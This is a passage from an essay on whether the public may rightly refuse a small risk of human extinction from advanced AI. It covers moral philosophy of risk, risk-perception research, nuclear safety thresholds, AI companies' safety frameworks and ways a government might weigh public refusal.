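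The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to the way the comparison works. As Chang reports Anderson's view, some goods have a weight, so people can add them up and choose the larger total, but mothers and friends have a status, and people deciding between them ask what they owe to each. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality*, Anderson (1993) argues that human life and the environment are not mere commodities either, and that cost-benefit analysis fails to account for their proper place in public life. Chang answers that people can compare things without adding anything up. A Monet is a better painting than a child's finger painting, though nobody could say by how many units. So a person could reject cost-benefit analysis and still judge the AI offer good on the whole.

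Raz also noticed that people make trades indirectly that they would refuse to make directly. They move to a distant city for a better-paid job and lose a friend as a result, but they wouldn't take cash to stop seeing that friend. Chang adds that many workers accept higher wages for jobs that expose them to carcinogens, although most people would refuse a lump sum for the same exposure. A survey about AI presents a direct trade between the benefit and the chance of everyone's death. Actual AI development looks more like taking the job, because the risk is mixed up with thousands of decisions about research, products and salaries. On Raz's view, a person could consistently refuse the survey's offer and accept an economy that runs the same risk.

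But Raz accepted indirect trades because they allow "individuals to strike their own balance" between the parts of their lives, whereas a company that risks human extinction strikes that balance for everybody.

All of this concerns money, and only some uses of it. Chang sets aside the case in which the million dollars would pay for an operation to save one's mother, because the money is then worth as much as her life. Raz and Anderson have in mind purchases such as cars, cruises and fine meals. If AI offers cures, a person who refuses it turns down a chance to save other people's lives, and the argument about friendship gives no reason to do that. Anderson's question about what people owe one another still applies, but people may owe something to the sick as well as to those whom the technology would endanger.

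### Actions that a decent person doesn't consider

Some people would never compare the options at all. In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, Williams (1973) describes a person for whom certain actions are unthinkable: doing them would never occur to this person, who would find it dishonourable even to treat them as options. Such a person might also regard some imaginable situations as so monstrous that working out in advance what to do in them would be insane, or at best frivolous. Williams was answering Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who urged people to think the unthinkable. Williams complains that utilitarians have something to say even about "the difference between massacring seven million, and massacring seven million and one."

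Williams thinks that for almost any type of action, someone could imagine consequences so awful that it would be right to do something else. But a person can admit this and still deny that everything depends on consequences. They could refuse to consider gambling with humanity for gain without claiming that the gamble would be wrong in every conceivable case.

One of Williams's examples closely resembles a choice that many AI researchers face. George, an unemployed chemist with small children, opposes chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague offers to get him a job developing them, and points out that if George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take his place. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams replies that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and that George would lose his integrity if he treated his deepest convictions as one more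 item in the calculation. A researcher who is told that competitors will build the dangerous system anyway could give the same reply.

The reply is less convincing in Williams's other example. Jim, a visitor to a South American town, comes across soldiers who are about to shoot 20 captives. The captain offers to free 19 if Jim shoots one, and the captives beg him to agree. Williams doubts that shooting is *obviously* right but allows that it may be right, and he finds it hard to imagine anyone thinking that Jim could just say it was none of his business. If Jim refused, a critic might call him squeamish. Williams thinks this charge adds nothing to the argument, because accepting it would mean treating Jim's horror as an unpleasant sensation, whereas Jim takes it as a sign that the act is wrong.

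A minister responsible for AI is more like Jim than George, because the families of people who died without a cure could truthfully say, "You could have prevented it." Ministers also have to think about catastrophes to prevent them. A government that found extinction too terrible to discuss could not decide how much to spend on detecting asteroids or which virology laboratories to inspect.

Officials could still weigh some considerations and exclude others. A judge weighs evidence but doesn't consider whether a bribe is large enough to accept. Similarly, a regulator might compare extinction risks in order to reduce them, but never ask how much profit would justify adding to them. This keeps part of what Williams describes, at least when the benefit is profit. If the benefit were saving dying patients, a regulator who refused to consider it would be neglecting part of the job.

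### A rule for people who have something to gain

Williams also describes what can happen once people begin to consider exceptions. They start by comparing extreme situations in which a forbidden act might be justified. After a while, extreme and ordinary cases seem to differ only in degree, and it seems irrational not to calculate in both. Someone who would accept a 1% risk of extinction to escape otherwise certain extinction might go on to ask what risk is worth taking for a cure for cancer, and then for faster economic growth. People who never consider exceptions avoid this progression.

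A firm rule has a further advantage when the people who estimate a risk would profit from a low figure. Suppose a company puts the risk of extinction from its new system at one in a million. An outsider thinks there is a 99% chance that the company is right, and a 1% chance that haste or ambition has led it to miss something and the real risk is 10%. The outsider's own estimate should then be:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

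The outsider's estimate is one in 1,000, a thousand times the company's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the company is wrong. If the company lowers its figure to one in a billion, the outsider's estimate hardly changes. So someone who gives the same answer at both levels of risk may not be ignoring the numbers. Few people trust AI companies to keep the technology safe, so this could explain many refusals.

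A successful gamble can also encourage worse ones. People tend to think it is acceptable to do what someone has already done, especially if the act was public and the person had some standing. Williams calls this the precedent effect. If a gamble with a 1% risk of extinction turned out well, as it very likely would, many people would probably take the result as proof that the critics had been wrong, and the next company might find it easier to defend a risk of 2%. Williams notes that those who follow a bad precedent are confused, because their situation differs from the original one. But the calculation still has to include the effects of their confusion.

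But a rule justified by its results should give way when the results clearly change. Suppose independent testers examined the system for years and agreed that its risk to human survival was one in a billion. Most of the outsider's doubt would disappear, along with most of this reason for refusing, and anyone who still refused would need another argument.

A supporter of the rule can answer that interested parties always think the case for an exception is clear. Williams writes that if Jim refused and the captain said, "You leave me with no alternative," the captain would be lying, "like most who use that phrase." One solution is to allow exceptions but forbid anyone who would profit from an exception to declare one. Even then, the rule would sometimes block a gamble worth taking, and people who could have lived would die. Whether the rule is still justified depends on how often interested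 experts underestimate the danger, which is a question of fact. This defence is therefore itself a kind of calculation, and it gives people a reason to reject a particular company's figures but not all figures.

### Gambling with everyone else's lives

If launching superintelligence is like risky surgery, as Bostrom suggests, a small group of developers would be operating on eight billion people who had not agreed to it. In *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, the philosopher Roeser regards imposing risks on people against their will as morally questionable, whatever the expected number of deaths.

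Ordinary people seem to agree that risk involves more than the number of deaths. Roeser describes research by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, who asked laypeople how many deaths various technologies and activities cause each year. The laypeople's answers were close to those of experts, but the two groups differed considerably when asked how risky the same things were. Experts mostly equated risk with annual deaths, while laypeople also considered whether people had chosen the risk, whether there were alternatives and whether those in danger shared the benefits. Slovic's group eventually listed 18 such considerations. So the public may disagree with experts about a risk even when it knows the death toll.

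But almost every large technology endangers people who never agreed to it. Cars kill pedestrians, and a power station can poison people who voted against it. If everyone in danger had to consent, a single person could stop any project. Refusing a technology could also violate this requirement, because a patient who will die without a new treatment hasn't agreed to go without it. One could reply that withholding a treatment is different from imposing a risk, but this relies on the distinction between acts and omissions that many critics of refusal reject.

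Anyone who makes the argument from consent therefore has to explain how AI differs from cars. Most people endangered by traffic also benefit from it, and many endanger others in the same way when they drive. Legislators can study last year's accidents and lower the speed limit, and a court can make a careless driver pay. These arrangements partly make up for the lack of individual consent. Roeser similarly argues that people have opportunities to reduce chronic risks such as traffic, whereas a catastrophe may be impossible to stop once it has begun. After an extinction nobody could sue, pay compensation or vote the government out, so anything that takes the place of consent has to come before the AI is launched.

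That is a reason to ask people first, and they might say yes. If a large majority accepted a 1% risk in a fair vote, most of the complaint about a few people gambling with everyone's lives would no longer apply. Children, future generations and the outvoted minority would still not have agreed, but the same is true of most laws.

A related argument starts from what members of a society owe one another. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, notes that many people want society to provide certain essentials to everyone, even if this makes the economy somewhat less efficient, and argues that physical safety is a strong candidate for being one of them. Someone who agrees can object to endangering people's basic security even if the total gain exceeds the expected loss. But the priority has limits, and Keating compares it to the view that everyone should have health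 insurance unless providing it would ruin the economy. Health is also an essential, so an AI that cured diseases would help to provide one essential while putting another, safety, at risk.

### What fear can show

Many experts see the public's fear of new technology as a source of error. Sunstein argues that strong emotions make people focus on a terrible outcome and forget how unlikely it is. Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, proposes that emotions also help people see how a risk bears on what they value. Some people worry that leaving nuclear waste for later generations would reflect badly on their society. An estimate of the chance that those generations will find a way to deal with the waste does not address that concern. In a survey Kahan cites, 87% of people who opposed more gun control said it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for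 self-protection, even if gun control greatly reduced crime.

Kahan and colleagues, including Slovic, tested the two views of emotion by asking people about nanotechnology. About 80% of them had heard little or nothing about it. If people use their feelings only to make up for missing information, feelings should matter less to those who know more. Instead, feelings had more influence on views about risks and benefits among people who already knew something about nanotechnology, and among those who received information before answering. Kahan does not consider the study conclusive, and it can't show that anyone's feelings were right, since people may have used the information mainly to work out which side they were on.

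Roeser makes the bolder claim that emotions such as sympathy and indignation help people notice unfairness and coercion, which a count of deaths leaves out. Some of the evidence comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. They did as well as before on intelligence tests and still knew that lying and stealing are wrong, but they became inconsiderate and took wild risks in a gambling experiment. Even if people need emotions to make good decisions, though, they may still be wrong to dread AI.

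Fear can also express prejudice. Kahan describes surgical patients who want to know whether their surgeon has HIV. Some calmly accept many larger risks of surgery, and their fear of this one may express condemnation of people they associate with AIDS. Williams imagines a majority so bigoted that the presence of a harmless minority makes them miserable. A government that counted this misery regardless of its cause might conclude that it should remove the minority. So people's dread of AI can't justify a refusal just because they feel it. Anyone defending the refusal has to show that the dread responds to something that matters morally.

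Hayenhjelm (2020), in *Are Moral Emotions Key to Informed Risk Decisions?*, presses Roeser to say what makes an emotion correct. Roeser (2020), in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, answers that moral truths are the standard, but that people grasp them imperfectly and should check their emotions against facts, logic and other people's points of view. Roeser adds that agreement can be more dangerous than disagreement, because it can hide a group's mistakes from its members. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't tell people what to conclude when some of them still find a technology disgusting after long discussion.

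The case of the surgeon suggests a more practical test. A person can ask which feature of the risk causes the feeling, and then whether the same feature bothers them elsewhere. If someone dreads AI because a few people could kill everyone without asking, they should also object to a private laboratory that secretly makes a deadly virus. If the laboratory doesn't trouble them, their dread probably has another source, such as a dislike of machines that seem human or of the people who build them. The test can expose some prejudices, but a consistent bigot would pass it, so the feature must also be one that the person could defend to those on the other side. A developer can understand and answer the complaint that the public was never asked, but a person's disgust at people like the developer gives the developer no reason to do anything.

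The same test should apply to enthusiasm for AI. Kahan notes evidence that feelings affect scientists' judgments of risk much as they affect the public's. A developer whose excitement about AI leads them to accept a 1% risk of extinction should ask whether they would accept the same risk from a rival's project.

### Is the offer taboo or tragic?

Societies already trade lives for ordinary goods. In *Pricelessness and Life*, Keating (2005) writes that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi saw a tragic conflict at the centre of accident law. The law honours the ideal that life is beyond price but also puts a price on life, because some safety measures cost more than they are worth. Keating thinks people must trade lives even for goods as mundane as convenience. The AI offer therefore can't be taboo merely because lives are at stake.

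The type of benefit AI would provide makes a large difference, because the offer is a taboo trade-off if the benefit is wealth but closer to a tragic one if it is cures and longer lives. The table shows how well each defence of refusal holds up under the two descriptions.

| Reason for refusing | The benefit is wealth | The benefit is cures and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| Survival has no price | Strong if the money would buy luxuries | Weak, because nobody is offering a price |
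| A decent person wouldn't consider it | Officials can exclude profit, as judges exclude bribes | Officials have to consider the patients |
| A firm rule protects against biased estimates | Strong, because those who estimate the risk may profit | Estimates may still be biased, but the rule now costs lives |
| Nobody agreed to the gamble | Strong, especially if few people would get the wealth | Still applies, but the sick have not agreed to go without cures |
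| Fear and indignation reveal a wrong | Indignation may be a response to unfairness | Compassion for the sick is a reason to accept |

The arguments about bias and consent weaken least when the benefit is a cure rather than wealth. A company trying to cure cancer can still underestimate a danger, and it still needs some authority to endanger people who would rather not take the risk. The first two reasons depend much more on the benefit being something that money can buy, so a person who relies on them should be willing to reconsider for a cure.

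The reframing experiments showed that people often accept a taboo trade once someone describes it as tragic, so it matters which description is true. Extra income might buy a rich family a cruise and a poor family vaccines, so the same economic growth can pay for luxuries in one country and save lives in another. To tell whether the trade is taboo or tragic, people would need to know what the gains would buy, and for whom.

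People would also need to know whether the gamble is the only way to get the cures. If a narrower AI system with no risk of extinction could find the same medicines just as soon, refusing the dangerous one would take nothing from patients. The gamble would then risk human survival only for profit, prestige or convenience, which would make it a taboo trade after all.

People who face a tragic choice may have helped to create it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* compares Agamemnon, who sacrificed his daughter Iphigenia to get fair winds for his fleet, to a warmongering politician who must either make some ruthless sacrifice or abandon the war in disgrace. Both of the politician's options are terrible, but partly because of a plan that he could give up. An AI company may say that it has to launch a dangerous system because a rival will otherwise launch a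 worse one. That may be true, but the company may have helped to start the race. Before other people accept that someone has to take the gamble, they can reasonably ask whether the companies could stop racing.

Even when lives are at stake on both sides, accepting the gamble immediately may not save the most people. Suppose that waiting five years would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5%. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the delay would prevent 40 million expected deaths. If every death counts equally, waiting is better as long as AI would have prevented fewer than 8 million deaths a year in the meantime, about 13% of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. If AI could prevent half of those 60 million deaths from the start, 150 million people it could have saved would die during the delay, and anyone who still wanted to wait would have to justify to them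 why their lives should not decide the matter.

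## Should public refusal set the limit on AI risk?

People can have good reasons to refuse a gamble with human survival, but a government that accepts those reasons still has to decide how much a refusal should count. It needs someone to set a risk threshold, the level of risk above which an activity may not go ahead. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to find acceptable levels by studying the risks people accept in daily life and by asking them directly. Neither method has produced a threshold that regulators could simply adopt, and both have trouble accounting for people who refuse a risk at any level.

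### Inferring the limit from how people live

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that society had already found, by trial and error, a roughly ideal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. If so, researchers should be able to tell from accident records how much risk people accept for a given benefit. Starr compared death rates with estimated benefits for activities such as mining, driving and flying, and concluded that acceptable risk rises with about the third power of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk and still be acceptable.

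Starr also concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept risks about 1,000 times as great from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from things they don't choose, such as food preservatives. Applying this ratio to AI would quantify the complaint about consent. If people would take a 1% risk of death to gain some benefit for themselves, others could impose a risk of only one in 100,000 on them for the same benefit.

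Starr's ratio is not very robust. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with his data and got very different results.

| Basis of the estimate | Power of the benefit | Effect of doubling the benefit on acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's conclusion | 3 | 8 times as high |
| Voluntary activities, recalculated | 1.8 | 3.5 times as high |
| Involuntary activities, recalculated | About 6 | About 64 times as high |
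| Miners' pay above a basic wage | About 1 | Twice as high |

Starr had only four data points for involuntary risks. One was natural hazards, which have no benefit, so Otway and Cohen left it out and fitted their curve to the other three. Their curves for voluntary and involuntary risks cross, which means no single ratio between the two can be right.

The benefits are uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, while Otway and Cohen used another reasonable method and got $100. If acceptable risk rises with the third power of the benefit, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk a thousandfold. Estimates of the benefits of advanced AI would be much more uncertain.

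Accident records also don't show what people believed when they took a risk, or whether they had a better option. A miner may take a dangerous job because the town has no other work. For extinction, there is no record to study. Governments have kept nuclear arsenals for decades, which shows that leaders were willing to risk catastrophe, but not that the people in danger agreed to it.

### Asking people directly

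In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues instead asked 76 people, mostly members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, about 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccinations and nuclear power. Participants judged either the benefits or the risks of each, then said whether its current level of risk was acceptable.

Participants in the study by Fischhoff's team thought most of the risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society has already found the right balance. Existing risks also had little relation to benefits. But when the team adjusted the risks to the levels participants called acceptable, more beneficial activities had higher acceptable risks. Starr was therefore right that people tolerate more risk for more benefit.

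Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein write in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that, besides whether they choose a risk, people consider how familiar and controllable it is, whether it could cause a catastrophe and whether its burdens are fair. These features tend to go together, so researchers can reduce most of them to two: how much people dread a risk and how well they understand it. Dread matters more. The more people dread a technology, the more they want its risk reduced and the more strictly they want it regulated.

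Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 83 Americans. Participants ranked the risks in nearly the same order as people had almost 40 years earlier, although dread had become more influential. On a scale where each participant gave the least risky item a 10, nuclear power averaged 64 and motor vehicles 50, even though cars kill far more people. Both samples were small and unrepresentative, but such similar rankings from such different groups suggest that people's views of risk are more than a reaction to the latest news, which gives regulators some reason to take them seriously.

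The study shows less about people who refuse a risk absolutely than about people who want better odds. Participants who called an activity too risky had to complete the sentence "To be acceptable, it would have to be ____ times safer." The instructions defined a risk as acceptable when reducing it further would not be worth the cost. Someone who accepts no risk of extinction can't fill in the blank, because no number is large enough.

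### A number for nuclear power

Nuclear regulators had to choose a number for acceptable risk anyway. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for people living near a plant. Americans had about a one in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal allowed an extra annual risk of about one in 2 million.

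If a regulator applied the same limit to extinction from AI, the total risk over 75 years could be no more than about one in 27,000. The 1% risk in the Australian survey is roughly 270 times that limit. Most of the Australians supported a 10-year delay, but even that would leave a 0.5% risk, which is more than 130 times the limit.

The nuclear goal may still be too lenient for extinction, because it limits the danger to each person without considering how many would die together. Some analysts think that many deaths in one accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents, so they measure the harm from an accident that kills N people as N raised to some power above 1. With a power of 1.2, the death of 8 billion people at once would count as about 96 times as bad as 8 billion separate deaths, and the limit would fall to about one in 200 million a year. A small change in the power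 changes the limit greatly, and there is no obvious way to choose it.

Slovic and colleagues doubt that any simple formula of this kind can capture how much an accident matters to society. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody immediately, and experts expected few if any later deaths from cancer, yet it greatly affected the whole American nuclear industry. One explanation is that people saw the accident as evidence of what could go wrong at other plants. They might reasonably react the same way if an AI system escaped its developers' control but did little damage.

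Fischhoff (1994) argues in *Acceptable Risk* against using one limit for every technology. In their own lives, people accept different risks depending on what they stand to gain or lose. A driver may take a chance to overtake a slow car one day and put off a trip to avoid drunk drivers the next. A fixed limit for people living beside a factory also treats a worker who chose a cheap house near the gate the same as a child whose parents couldn't afford to leave when the factory opened.

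The US Environmental Protection Agency reached a similar conclusion when it reviewed the standards used by government agencies and independent institutions. It found no level of risk that was acceptable in all cases. The rules for choosing a level also conflicted. A presidential order required agencies to weigh the total costs and benefits of major regulations, but a court ruling on the chemical vinyl chloride barred the agency from considering cost when deciding what risk was acceptable. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that researchers could identify a socially acceptable threshold.

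These are good reasons not to copy the nuclear limit for AI, but they don't justify having no limit. The nuclear goal let people outside the industry see what the regulator considered safe enough and challenge it.

### Who decides for AI?

Most large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of these against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. No company had stated both the probability and the severity of harm it would tolerate.

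Some companies had defined severe harm. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's figures for misuse were more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it did not set a tolerance for losing control of an AI. Neither company said what probability of such an event it would consider unacceptable, so an outsider couldn't tell whether they would accept a 1% risk or only one in a million.

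The public had almost no part in setting these limits. Nearly every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10%, but for drawing on research and information shared through industry forums rather than for consulting the public.

Stelling and colleagues judged only what companies had put in their frameworks. A company could have a private numerical limit, or could consult the public without mentioning it. But a private limit is easier to abandon than a published one, because anyone can see when a company weakens a published limit. Several companies also measure their systems' risk relative to that of competitors' systems, so the whole industry could become less careful without any company appearing worse than the rest.

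One difficulty is that nobody can measure the risk precisely. Nuclear engineers can estimate a plant's risk by combining the failure rates of its pumps, valves and other parts. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain that modern AI systems don't divide into such parts and may also fail in new ways. They recommend placing AI risks in broad bands, each perhaps ten times as high as the one below. An assessor using these bands couldn't enforce fine distinctions, but could still reject a system whose risk was thousands of times over the limit.

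In 2024 the governance researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a way to deal with this uncertainty. A company would first decide how much risk is too much. It would then use that limit to work out which AI capabilities are too dangerous without stronger safeguards, and base most of its decisions on tests for those capabilities. They thought that regulators, rather than companies, should ultimately define the acceptable level of risk. Many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed include capability thresholds, so companies seem to have set these thresholds without publishing how much risk they consider too much.

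Lawmakers have so far left much of the choice to the companies. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. But the code sets no acceptable probability of catastrophe. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of those frameworks, so a company that promises very little is unlikely to be fined.

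The Australians surveyed about AI would probably not be content with this arrangement. Noetel reports that when they had to choose, 74% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, and 26% that it would regulate too much. About nine in ten said that safeguards such as independent audits would increase their trust. These answers suggest that people want someone other than the companies to check AI systems, but they don't show whether people want to set the limit themselves.

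### Should experts correct the public?

Sunstein has argued that a democratic government should respond to people's values but not to their mistakes. A government that acts on exaggerated fears or misapplied rules of thumb may cause deaths. Sunstein therefore wants specialists who are somewhat protected from public alarm to weigh the costs and benefits. Suppose someone refuses an AI because they believe humanity would be completely safe without it. An official who knows about the risks from pandemics and nuclear war would not respect that person's values by acting on that mistake.

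Slovic replies that experts and the public often mean different things by risk. Experts mostly count annual deaths, while laypeople also consider factors such as the threat to future generations. Slovic has described defining risk as an exercise of power, because different definitions lead to different policies. Even counting deaths requires deciding whether the death of someone who was already very ill counts as much as the death of a healthy person, a value judgment that engineers have no special training to make.

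Kahan, writing with Slovic and others, took this objection further, arguing that if fear partly expresses a view about what a good society would allow, specialists who treat it as a factual error are overruling people's values. Citizens are entitled to vote on those values, and expertise in engineering or economics doesn't give specialists the right to decide them.

Both sides are right about some refusals. An expert can point out that someone has treated a 1% risk and a one-in-a-billion risk as the same, when the first is ten million times as high. But an expert can't show whether extinction is 99 times or 9,999 times as bad as losing 20 extra years of life, and whether a person should accept a 1% risk depends on that comparison. Sunstein's case is also weaker for AI than for well-understood hazards, because experts disagree widely about the facts. Noetel reports estimates of the chance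 of catastrophe that range from 2% to 25%, so officials have no agreed figure to use in correcting anyone.

Officials can't avoid the problem by guessing what people value, either. Fischhoff notes that risk professionals disagree about what the public wants, and that they meet ordinary people too rarely and live too differently from them to know.

According to Slovic and colleagues, Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas criticized the argument about risk perception in 1982. They said that people in these disputes are really arguing about whether the institutions in charge are legitimate, and about who gets the benefits and who bears the hazards. If they are right, a more accurate risk estimate would do little to change the mind of someone who thinks a company has no right to gamble with everyone's life. Slovic and colleagues answer that understanding how people think about risk can still improve policy,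 even if it can't settle every question.

### Four roles for a refusal

Even if the public's values should count, officials need to know how to count them when people disagree. Suppose a technology would certainly give everyone 20 more years of life but has a 1% risk of causing extinction, and half the public accepts it while half refuses. At a risk of one in 1,000, 65% would accept it, rising to 80% at one in 100,000 and 90% at one in a billion. The remaining 10% would refuse at any risk. In this invented example, the level of risk a government could accept depends heavily on the role it gives to refusal.

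| Role of refusal | Decision at a 1% risk | Decision at a one-in-a-billion risk |
|---|---|---|
| Veto for each person | Block | Block |
| Ceiling at the risk two thirds would accept | Block | Allow, if the technology passes other tests |
| One weight among others | Depends on how bad refusers think extinction is | Allow, unless an absolute refusal has infinite weight |
| Starting point for deliberation | Find out why people refuse | Find out why people still refuse |

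Fischhoff proposes something close to a veto, under which a technology would be acceptable only if its benefits outweighed its risks for every member of society. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis allows a project if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if the losers are never compensated. Fischhoff wants to protect people from repeatedly being the losers. Compensation can sometimes persuade them to accept a risk, but for a risk of extinction it would have to come in advance.

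Fischhoff accepts some compromises because nobody could interview everyone affected by a technology. Officials might instead study which trade-offs most people would accept if they understood them. A strict veto would be hard to defend in the example, because 10% of people could deny everyone else 20 years of life over a one-in-a-billion risk.

A ceiling lets people who always refuse influence the limit without deciding it alone. If the government requires acceptance by two thirds of the public, a risk of one in 1,000 just fails and a risk of one in 100,000 passes, so the limit lies between them. If the government left out the 10% who always refuse, acceptance of a one in 1,000 risk would rise to about 72%, and the technology could go ahead at that level.

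But the choice of two thirds is a value judgment. If a bare majority were enough, a 1% risk would be exactly at the ceiling, and one person's change of mind could decide whether humanity took it. A ceiling must also be tied to a particular benefit, since people who would accept a one in 1,000 risk for 20 more years of life might not accept it for cheaper electricity. A risk below the ceiling isn't automatically worth taking, so officials should still ask whether there is a safer way to get the same benefit.

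**One weight among others.** Economists would be more likely to count refusals as one cost in a larger calculation. Suppose that everyone has 40 years left to live, and that those who accept the offer care only about their own lives. For each of them, the gamble is worth 19.4 extra years. For each person who refuses, let L be the loss from extinction, in years of life. The gamble then has a positive total value if:

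19.4 + (0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × L) > 0, so L < 3,920

The calculation favours the gamble if those who refuse think extinction is less than 196 times as bad as 20 extra years are good. People who refuse at 1% but accept at one in 1,000 could have a figure anywhere from 99 to 999, so the survey doesn't show whether theirs is below 196. If someone's refusal is absolute, their figure is infinite and that one person outweighs everyone else. Officials can prevent this by capping the figure, but then they have decided to overrule that person before doing the calculation.

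**A starting point for deliberation.** Officials could instead treat refusals as a reason to ask more questions. Some people may want a lower risk, which is a reason to spend more time on safety research. Others may not believe the company's estimate but change their minds if independent testers confirm it. Those who object to a company making the decision might accept the result of a referendum. People who accepted the offer might also change their minds after hearing from those who refused.

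In 2023, Stanford University and Meta brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to hear from experts and discuss how AI chatbots should behave. The exercise showed that large groups in several countries can discuss AI policy in this way, although chatbot behavior is a much easier subject than an acceptable chance of extinction.

Deliberation may still leave the public evenly divided, and Fischhoff suggests a way to break the tie. If a technology failed to offer everyone an acceptable deal, its supporters would have to improve the deal or show why it deserved an exception, though the technology would not be banned automatically. If it passed this test, the burden would fall on its opponents. In the example, the burden would fall on the company because half the public had refused.

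A ceiling and deliberation could also work together. Discussion would help officials find out what people mean by their refusals, and officials could then base the ceiling on the answers of those who want better odds. Lowering the ceiling would not address the complaints of people who object to the act of building the technology, or to who decides. Officials would have to answer them with an argument or a fair vote.

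### Zero, borders and people not yet born

Someone who demands zero risk from a technology that nobody has built yet is clearly telling a regulator not to allow it. But a regulator can't use zero as a safety standard for systems that already exist. No test could prove that a system has no chance of causing a catastrophe, so every system would fail, including one that made people safer overall. The demand also doesn't help an official decide how much to spend on reducing a risk from one in 1,000 to one in a million.

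A refusal at a 1% risk is useful information, even from someone who would also refuse at one in a billion. If most people refuse at 1%, a government that wants majority support must set its limit below 1%. It can then ask about smaller risks to find out how far below.

A harder problem is that Australians, who are only about one in 300 of the world's people, cannot accept or refuse the risk for everyone else. Any country that accepts the gamble and builds the technology endangers everyone, so a country's refusal makes its own people safer only if every other country that could build the technology also refuses.

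This is a reason to give refusal more weight than acceptance when countries disagree. But if the most cautious country could always decide for the world, a single government could keep new medicines from patients everywhere. The countries able to build the technology could agree on a shared limit, but people in other countries would bear the same risk and could reasonably ask for a say.

Future people can't vote, but counting their lives can cut the break-even risk from one in three to one in 50 million. Laypeople may represent them better than experts do in one respect, because laypeople consider threats to future generations when they judge a risk. An expert who corrected the public by citing annual deaths might remove that consideration from the public's judgment.

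But people alive today do not protect the interests of future people very reliably either. In the experiments on Parfit's three outcomes, most people did not find extinction uniquely bad unless they first read about a long and happy future. A government could appoint someone to speak for future people. That person would usually have strong reasons to oppose a risk of extinction, but might support a small one if the technology would lengthen the lives of every later generation and nobody could find a safer way to do it.
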